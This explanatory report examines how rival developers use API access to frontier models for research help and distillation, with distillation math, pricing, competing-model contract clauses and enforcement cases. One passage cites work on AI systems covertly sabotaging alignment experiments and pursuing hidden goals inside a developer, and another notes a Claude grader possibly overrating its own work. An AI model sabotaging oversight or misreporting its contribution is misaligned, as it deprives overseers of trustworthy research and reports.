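# How rival developers use API access and distillation to speed up their own AI research

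## Why AI research automation is usually treated as a danger inside the developer

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They use these models in their own work and also sell access to them over the internet. Some of their customers are rival developers, which build competing AI models. A rival developer can use the model it buys access to for its own research, or it can train its own model on that model's outputs, which is called distillation.

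Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the severe risks the company tracks and the safeguards each one requires. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The company tests its new models to see whether they have reached these thresholds. Several frameworks also set a threshold for AI research automation, which means AI systems doing the work of developing AI. This threshold is unusual because a model doesn't hurt anyone by writing good training code. The worry is how a large amount of such code would affect the pace of AI progress.

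### How faster research could become dangerous

The feared sequence starts with ordinary work such as writing the software that trains a model, running experiments, checking results and preparing data. Models have quickly become good at much of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Being able to reproduce a paper falls well short of being able to come up with the idea for one, but a researcher who lacks the basic skill will struggle with the harder one.

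If models do more of this work, the same staff can run more experiments each month and the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at research than the last, so the one after it may come sooner still. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no human involved. The danger could arise before then. In May, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, objected to a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. METR said the company's argument missed the possibility that research speeds up substantially while people are still doing part of it.

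Another danger is that automation could speed up capabilities more than safety work, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability is two years away and its safeguards take eighteen months to build and test, which leaves six months to spare. If capability progress doubles in speed and safety work doesn't, the ability arrives after one year, six months before the safeguards are ready. Governments usually need more than eighteen months to act, so they would be even further behind.

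The example assumes that safety work stays at its old speed, but it might speed up too, because the same models that write training code can run safety experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an open question, because existing data consist mostly of benchmark scores and may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether human oversight can keep up.

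Oversight could also weaken more directly, because the people who used to do the research would no longer see most of it. A post by astrangeattractor, also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, raises the possibility that AI systems sabotage alignment experiments, which test whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a company unknowingly hands its research over to a model that is covertly pursuing its own goals. This part of the argument assumes a misaligned model, but the part about lost time applies to any model that works fast enough.

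### How much of the research models already do

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its own model, Claude. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the model at least does large portions of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

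Claude did the grading, which is a caveat to these results. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 describes the procedure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, that bias could affect the whole index, and outsiders cannot check because they cannot inspect the records. Anthropic acknowledges the problem of using AI to evaluate AI work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Such a bias would explain the level more easily than the rise since February, though a sharp change in how staff write up their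 work could distort the rise too.

AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. METR estimated the speedup in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after an eleven-week investigation with access to internal data and staff. The blogger thezvi quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the gain, mainly by assisting researchers and only slightly by working alone. The estimate is a better check on Anthropic's index than a second survey would have been, because it relies on benchmark scores rather than anyone's rating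 of who did what. But the scores also come from Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

An old objection to this whole sequence is that research has bottlenecks. Extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve little if their experiments are all waiting for the same chips. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, and saw no evidence of one that would significantly hold back progress over the next twelve months. It added that its view had changed several times as new information came in and that it was not confident in its current one. The objection is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, but it has not been ruled out.

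Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. Within the portion of that research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability. The figures measure only the use of computing power, so they don't establish that the safeguards will be ready.

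### Internal use and stolen weights

Speeding up AI research takes a capable model, computing power for experiments, training code, and staff who know which experiments are worth running. A frontier developer has all of these in one place. This is the most obvious reason people associate the danger with internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models in its own work.

The developer's model is also better than anything on sale. Stix and colleagues expect companies to run their most advanced systems internally first, and suggest that some may never be released. Anthropic's case fits this so far. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the acceleration METR described were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Stix and colleagues reason that a company that can automate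 its own researchers, its scarcest labour, pulls further ahead of its competitors and has less reason to sell them the tool.

Models inside a company also have wider permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) considers a system that can call on other AI systems, modify the code they depend on, and start training runs that change how later systems behave. No single checkpoint, such as a request filter or a periodic audit, catches the combined risk of these abilities. Few outsiders monitor these systems, since most legal duties begin when a company releases a model. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure by companies.

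The second recognised source of danger is theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief with chips and competent engineers can run the model as much as their hardware allows, with nobody monitoring the requests, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The original developer has no way to switch it off. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models under its first heading. Under the second, it aims to prevent dangerous use through the company's products and within the company.

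Product safeguards usually target customers who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack, where a single good answer could do harm. Customers who want help training a language model look harmless by comparison, and nearly all of them are.

### What a customer gets

API (application programming interface) access is paid use of a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers. The customer's software sends requests and receives the model's outputs, but the customer never receives the weights and cannot use unreleased models. The payment covers the computing power needed to produce answers but none for training runs.

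Most customers can't use a better model to speed up AI research. A bank with access to the best model in the world has no model of its own to train and no staff to train one. A customer that is itself an AI developer already has both the models and the researchers.

| | The developer itself | A thief with the weights | An ordinary customer | A rival developer as customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Yes | Only if it stole one | No | No |
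| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power for AI experiments | Its own | Whatever it has | Little or none | Its own |
| Training code and research staff | Its own | Whatever it has | None | Its own |
| Who can limit or end the use | The developer | Nobody but the thief | The developer | The developer |

The usual view therefore has a narrow exception. A customer with its own computing power, training code and research staff can use a hosted model to speed up its AI research without ever obtaining the weights. Customers plainly want to do this, and AI researchers objected at once when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with limits on help for frontier model development. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Futurism, said the filters were already catching its programming for running models on graphics chips.

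Anthropic also treats the speed of other developers as a safety matter, at least when its own know-how could increase it. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details risked giving others a roadmap to go faster, which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He cited commercial sensitivity in the same sentence, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered. OpenAI faced a milder version of the choice that autumn and chose to publish. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported internal measurements of training progress while conceding that they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

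Even a rival developer is only a partial exception, first because the models it can rent lag behind those the seller uses internally. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to the Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its strictest biological and cyber safeguards. The model closest to what outsiders could rent that summer therefore gave Anthropic staff roughly half the benefit. These figures come from informal polls and self-reports, so the gap between the two models is more useful than the 12-fold estimate, which should be treated with caution.

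In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) working at any one time on its main internal platform. A customer trying to match that would pay the seller's price for every request, while Anthropic pays for chips and electricity. The customer would also run into limits on how many requests an account can send. The seller can filter requests by subject too, as it did with Fable 5.

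Finally, access can end without warning, for reasons unrelated to the customer. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic announced that a US export control order barred all foreign nationals from using it. The company said it could comply only by suspending the model for everyone. A rival that had built its research around Fable 5 would have lost access that day, whereas someone who had stolen the weights could have kept running the model. A rival that is cut off still keeps the code the model has already written and every output it has saved.

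## Two ways a rival gains from access: research help and distillation

A rival can use a hosted model for research help, which means having it do AI development work, such as writing code that the rival adds to its own software to run a training job or sort data. The rival can also save the model's outputs and use them as training data for distillation. In distillation, the rival adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, so that it behaves more like the hosted model, the teacher.

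Using a hosted model counts as distillation if its output guides the student model's training, either as text to imitate or as a score to raise. A rival could get research help without this, for example by building its whole training system with Claude's help and then training only on data from elsewhere.

Whether an output provides research help, distillation or both depends on what the rival does with it, which the seller usually can't see. An engineer at a rival company who asks a hosted model to fix a bug is getting research help. If the company saves the conversation and fine-tunes its own model on it (trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples), it is also using the conversation for distillation.

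### The development work a hosted model can do

Training a large model means splitting the model across many chips, keeping the chips in step and recovering when some fail. The software for this is long and hard to debug, and a hosted model can write a lot of it. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The card's examples of frontier model development are pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and AI chip design.

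Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure and advance research on model architecture. This is Anthropic's own description of activity on accounts it had banned, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying records.

Building reinforcement learning environments is another such task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An environment consists of the task, a place to work on it (such as a folder of code) and a check that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Developers need many environments, and writing them by hand is slow. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu had Claude write tasks, provide solutions and implement tests. The tasks and tests count as research help,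 because a model trained with them works out its own solutions and the tests score them. But if Zhipu trained its model to reproduce Claude's solutions, that part was distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) classifies this differently, counting the mass generation of reinforcement learning tasks as a goal of distillation campaigns.

A hosted model can also filter data. A developer starts with far more text than it wants to use, much of it junk, and a capable model can score documents for quality or spot duplicated and broken examples. The remaining text was written by other people, so the student doesn't learn to imitate the hosted model. The same is true of grading when the grades go into a report rather than into training. For example, a researcher can have the hosted model grade a thousand answers from each of two versions of a model, then keep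 the version that scores higher.

Finally, a hosted model can run experiments. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. This saves staff from watching a run overnight and restarting it when it crashes. SenseTime also had Claude write its distillation pipeline, so the research help was speeding up distillation.

Distillation from sampled answers mostly moves a student model towards its teacher's level. Help with training code isn't limited in this way, because a model can write good code that trains a better model than itself, though the rival still needs its own chips and staff.

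### How distillation works when the teacher is fully visible

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to shrink models that were too large and slow to serve to many users. They began by observing that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain information. A model that classifies a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between them reflects what the model has learned about how things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

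A classifier first computes a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the teacher's logits are $v_i$, its probability for answer $i$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and the last two are so small that they barely affect training. At a temperature of 5 they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student gets a clear signal that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

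The student has logits of its own, which give probabilities $q_i(T)$ by the same formula. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)$$

This is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the correct answer $c$ is known, the student can learn from that as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} - (1-\lambda)\,\log q_c(1)$$

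The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft part, which shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$. Without it, a temperature of 20 would make the teacher's influence 400 times weaker. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

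They tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information for the smaller one to recognise a 3.

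A language model does this kind of classification repeatedly, each time giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A developer can therefore apply the same loss at every token. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) says this requires the teacher's full distribution over next tokens and a shared tokenizer, meaning that both models cut text into the same pieces. Commercial models usually provide neither.

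### What API customers do instead

API customers usually see only the text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had already found a way to train on text alone, although they had full access to their teacher. They worked on machine translation and wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. For an input $x$ and possible outputs $y$, with $p$ for the teacher and $q_\theta$ for a student with weights $\theta$, the loss is

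$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}(\theta) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term, the best translation they could find from the teacher, and trained the student on that translation as if a human had written it. For one language pair, the teacher assigned this translation only 1.3% of its total probability on average. Still, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

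This is close to what a rival with API access does. It sends $N$ prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes its model to make each answer more likely, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_n|}\log q_\theta\big(y_{n,t} \mid x_n,\, y_{n,<t}\big)$$

Here $y_{n,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the $n$-th answer and $y_{n,<t}$ is everything before it. The formula contains no teacher probabilities, but if the answers are random samples from the teacher, the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the sum that Kim and Rush couldn't compute. The API customer is optimizing the same objective with noisier information, and so needs more examples. Withholding probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

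Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, call this the de facto standard for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude, and describe two weaknesses. The student sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own tendencies to drop. It also trains on continuing the teacher's text but later has to continue its own, where an early mistake can make everything after it worse. They propose recording the student's answers to the same prompts before training, then training it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. This takes no additional requests to the teacher. Text also mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* finds that a small student performs significantly worse when it has to learn the phrasing too.

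Most of the practical work is collecting and preparing the text. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. They also describe companies building software to automate the collection of the models' output, and specialist workers preparing it for training.

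### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its answer. One reason a rival would want traces is that each token in the saved text adds a term to the loss above. If the saved text for a hard mathematics problem is only the answer, "42", the student gets almost nothing to learn from, and it can produce the right number straight after the question only by memorising or guessing. A trace divides the problem into steps that the student may be able to learn.

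*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured the difference for models that carry out tasks on websites. A student trained on the teacher's actions and full reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks in the WebArena test, while one trained on the actions alone completed 33.6%. The reasoning helped, but most of the ability remained without it, perhaps because a sequence of clicks already shows the intermediate steps, which a bare numerical answer does not.

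The same experiments suggest that the traces have to show the teacher's actual reasoning. A student trained on traces from Gemini 3 Pro with a large thinking budget reached only 24.4%. The larger budget did not make the visible traces longer, and the researchers suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning in hidden text and showed a summary. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering the traces lowered student accuracy by up to 61.3%, even though the teacher's final answers stayed correct.

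Developers have responded by hiding or summarising their models' reasoning traces, but a rival can partly replace them. *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier work, Trace Inversion, in which another model generated plausible reasoning to fit a known answer. Student models trained on the generated traces did better than those trained on answers alone, and in some settings better than those trained on the original traces, though results in coding were weaker. A rival may therefore need only the teacher's answers and a decent model of its own to fill in the steps.

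### When the hosted model is the judge

Suppose a rival's model writes eight answers to a question, a hosted model scores each one against a list of criteria, and the rival uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student never trains on a sentence that the hosted model wrote. If $r(x,y)$ is the hosted model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, training looks for the weights that maximise

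$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

which is the average score of the student's own answers. In fine-tuning on sampled text, the teacher writes the answer. Here the student writes it, and the hosted model decides how strongly to encourage it.

Training a student model on a hosted model's scores counts as distillation, because those scores directly determine how the student's weights change. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses "distillation" for training in which the student produces answers and updates on feedback derived from the teacher. Anthropic included requests for such scores when it accused DeepSeek of distillation, saying they made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning." The same score is research help if it is only used in a report comparing two models.

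Filtering can also count as distillation. If the hosted model picks the best of the student's own answers and the rival then fine-tunes the student on them, each decision to keep or discard an answer works as a reward of one or zero. Using the hosted model to remove broken web pages isn't distillation, because it doesn't reward any of the student's answers.

How a use is classified can affect whether a contract forbids it. A ban on training with a model's outputs plainly covers sampled answers. Whether it covers a score of 7 out of 10 is more debatable, since nobody trains the student to write "7". Such a ban wouldn't cover research help. A ban on developing competing models covers all three. Anthropic has one, according to the passage Willison quotes, so a rival that uses Claude as a judge would break its terms however that use is classified.

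Detection is harder. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by patterns such as huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, since any one prompt can look harmless. Using a model as a judge at scale can produce a similar pattern, because every request repeats the same criteria and reinforcement learning needs new scores throughout training. But a bank that checks its customer service chatbot every night also sends the same criteria thousands of times, and a provider can't tell from the requests alone whether the scores go to a manager or into a training run. A rival can also collect one large batch of scores, train its own judge on them and stop sending requests. Hiding the reasoning trace offers little protection, because the rival mainly wants the score.

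Research help is even harder to spot than distillation, because a few hundred engineers at a rival asking for help with training code look like any other engineers. A seller can screen requests by subject, but this will also flag university researchers and companies that tune small models for their own use.

### How both routes differ from theft, benchmarking and a developer's own distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to copy the model, but could still use it as a teacher whose every probability and internal value is visible. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods for such teachers can match hidden states and attention scores (internal signals that no API returns) as well as probabilities. A rival with API access has to train a separate model that approximates the teacher on whatever the rival asked it about. According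 to The Straits Times, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

Benchmarking a competitor means giving its model and one's own the same test questions and comparing the results. The rival doesn't use the hosted model for development work or train its own model on the answers. The results may still influence what the rival works on next, but so would a published leaderboard. Benchmarking also takes far fewer queries than distillation, since a typical test has hundreds or thousands of questions. The risk is that the rival keeps the answers and could later add them to a training set.

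Developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a typical case. DeepSeek fine-tuned six student models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (individual weights), on 800,000 samples, going through the data two or three times. Although it owned the teacher, DeepSeek trained the students on text rather than on the teacher's probabilities. The students came from the Qwen and Llama families, whose tokenizers differ from the teacher's, so matching probabilities directly would have been awkward.

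Distillation uses the same technique with or without permission. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. A small company that openly fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of Claude's answers may be breaking its contract without doing illicit distillation in this sense.

### What a million answers cost

If answers averaged 5,000 tokens including reasoning, one million exchanges, roughly the size of DeepSeek's training set, would produce 5 billion output tokens. At $25 per million, those tokens would cost $125,000. The 5,000-token average is an illustrative assumption, and real answers range from a few words to far longer.

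That price applies to Claude Opus 5, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed a lower rate for the newer Opus 5.5 and a higher one for Fable 5.2. Customers who can wait for their results pay half.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | One million answers of 5,000 tokens | With the discount for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
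| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The table leaves out the cost of prompts, which is small when they are short. A million prompts of 1,000 tokens each would add $5,000 on Opus 5. Prompts account for more of the cost when the model is used as a judge, because it reads a long answer and returns a short score. If it reads 5,000 tokens and writes 50 for each score, a million scores on Opus 5 cost $26,250, about a fifth as much as a million answers.

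Coding work costs more per exchange because the model rereads files as it goes. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which together cost $0.50. A rival could instead spend the $125,000 on 250,000 such sessions of research help, although a demanding session can use many times more tokens than the example.

These sums cover only the requests. The rival also pays for the chips that train the student model, for answers it throws away and, if the seller has barred it, for getting around the ban. Even so, the price of the tokens is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train large models.

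## Bans on building competing models, and how they have been enforced

Token prices would deter few rivals, so sellers rely on contracts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) each have a competing-model clause, which forbids customers from using the service to build or train rival models or products. The wording differs, so work that breaches one company's terms can comply with another's.

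### What the four companies forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers to use Claude to develop a rival product, such as an AI model that competes with Claude, without Anthropic's express approval. The ban depends on the purpose of the access, so it covers research help as well as distillation. Customers also may not resell, reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or help anyone else do so.

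OpenAI's ban covers fewer products. In its services agreement for businesses, OpenAI forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with what it sells. A company can therefore build a code editor that competes with OpenAI's coding tool, as long as it doesn't use the outputs to develop a competing model. "Develop" is broader than "train", and output includes code, so the ban also appears to cover using OpenAI's models to help with research on a competing model.

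OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also include an exemption that lets customers use outputs to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, such as a filter that sorts incoming emails. The current agreement refers to a "Permitted Exception" in the same place. The 2023 terms forbid model extraction, which means reconstructing a model from its answers, as a kind of reverse engineering.

Google's terms for the Gemini API, like OpenAI's, forbid customers to develop competing models but not other competing products. xAI has the broadest ban, which forbids business customers to use a service to help develop any product "similar to or competitive with" that service. This would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

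| Terms | Bans training competing models | Bans other competing products | Bans reverse engineering | Exception in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uses Anthropic expressly approves |
| Anthropic, consumer | Yes, and perhaps training any model | Yes | Yes | None |
| OpenAI, business | Yes | No | Yes | Models that classify or organise data |
| Google, Gemini API | Yes | No | Yes | None |
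| xAI, business | Yes | Yes, even similar ones | Yes | None |

In its consumer terms, Anthropic forbids users to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". It isn't clear whether "any" means any model at all or only models that compete. A student who trains a spam filter on Claude's answers would breach the terms only on the first reading.

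The ban also applies to customers who buy through another company. Anthropic (2024) uses nearly the same wording in its terms for customers who get Claude through Google Cloud, and customers who buy OpenAI's services through the reseller Carahsoft agree to the same restriction. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which outsiders rarely see.

Anthropic gives two reasons for its ban in *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*. The first is that a model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use it. The second is that customers who train competing models are using Anthropic's infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. Neither reason is about rivals speeding up their research. The commercial reason fits the ban better, because Anthropic lets customers train models that don't compete with its own,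 and those could lack the same safety measures. Anthropic could reply that a competing model is likely to be more capable, and so more dangerous without them.

### How far "competing" reaches

Cursor is a difficult case because it is a code editor that offers models from several developers but also trains its own. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, relaying a CNBC report, says Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released publicly. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to help Cursor train programming models, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). By July, SpaceX's AI unit was selling Grok 4.5, which it had "trained alongside Cursor", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk called it "an Opus-class model", a reference to Anthropic's Claude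 Opus.

Cursor was selling access to Claude while helping to train a competitor. That alone doesn't breach Anthropic's clause, which forbids using Claude to build a competing product but doesn't forbid competing. But a code editor can record which suggestions its users accept, and these records make good training data. If Claude wrote the suggestions, a model trained on the records learns partly from Claude's output and partly from the programmers' judgement. Outsiders can't tell whether Cursor trained on such records or whether Anthropic had approved it.

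University researchers are usually too small to compete with anyone, but others can build on their models. In 2023 a Stanford group fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. It released the result, Alpaca, for non-commercial use only, partly because of OpenAI's ban on competing models. Alpaca followed general instructions, so the exemption for classifiers wouldn't have covered it. Whether such a model competes may also depend on how it is used later. If the researchers publish the weights and a company builds a chatbot on them, their work has contributed to a competing product.

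Safety comparisons are also difficult because they can help a rival improve a competing product, for example if it tests how often Claude refuses dangerous requests and then retrains its own model to match. None of the clauses in the table exempts this. In practice developers do permit safety testing by rivals, and in August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. Such tests depend on the goodwill of the seller, which may be reluctant to allow them when the results could embarrass it.

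An engineer at a rival developer who has Claude repair a training script is clearly using it to build a competing model, while a colleague who has it repair the payroll software probably isn't. Work on the website where customers use the rival's chatbot falls in between, because the site is part of a competing product but has nothing to do with AI research. Anthropic can rarely see what a request is for, so it is much easier to bar a whole company than to police what its staff do.

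### Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025

Anthropic reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025, while the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before withdrawing nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3 models. Anthropic said it was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, added that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

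The stated reasons were therefore capacity and competition. AI Central's *Access Revoked* probably goes too far in treating the episode as enforcement of the competing-model clause. Anthropic didn't publicly accuse Windsurf of a breach, and OpenAI never owned Windsurf. Anthropic's current standard terms also let it end any contract on 30 days' notice, even without a breach. Claude returned to Windsurf's product soon after OpenAI's bid collapsed and Cognition bought the company in July.

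On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was "industry standard". It called the decision disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

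OpenAI was defending a use that Anthropic said it would continue to allow, but the companies disagreed about what OpenAI's staff had been doing with Claude. AI Central describes it as internal benchmarking, which would support OpenAI's account, whereas Anthropic's statement suggests the staff were also getting help with their work. Neither company published records that would settle the question. If Anthropic was right, one frontier developer was using another's model for research help. Even so, Anthropic presented this as a matter of contract and did not argue that faster research at OpenAI would be dangerous.

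### OpenAI and Cursor in 2026

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it wouldn't supply Cursor with its next model, Astra. Unlike the standard terms, this custom contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so OpenAI didn't have to show that Cursor had done anything wrong.

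OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that Musk admitted xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. Musk called this an industry standard, according to AI Central. OpenAI had used the same phrase to defend itself a year earlier, but about evaluation rather than distillation.

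Cursor chief executive Michael Truell said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He played down the effect, saying OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux as saying "It boils down to trust", and Musk as saying he couldn't care less.

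Even with the cutoff, programmers could have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Cursor would have lost its bundled access and any contractual right to future models. The research firm IDC (2026) argued that the decision turned model access into a "competitive instrument" and helped Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, by removing a leading alternative. That is an analyst's inference, but it is compatible with OpenAI's account, since OpenAI could have both distrusted Cursor and profited from losing it as a customer.

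Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, by contrast, said the company would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor and was "excited for what comes next with them at SpaceX", Engadget reports. A year earlier, Anthropic had cut back Windsurf's access to Claude because of reports that a rival might buy it, whereas a rival had already bought Cursor. The competing-model clause doesn't explain the difference, because its wording would have allowed Anthropic to question Cursor's work on Grok.

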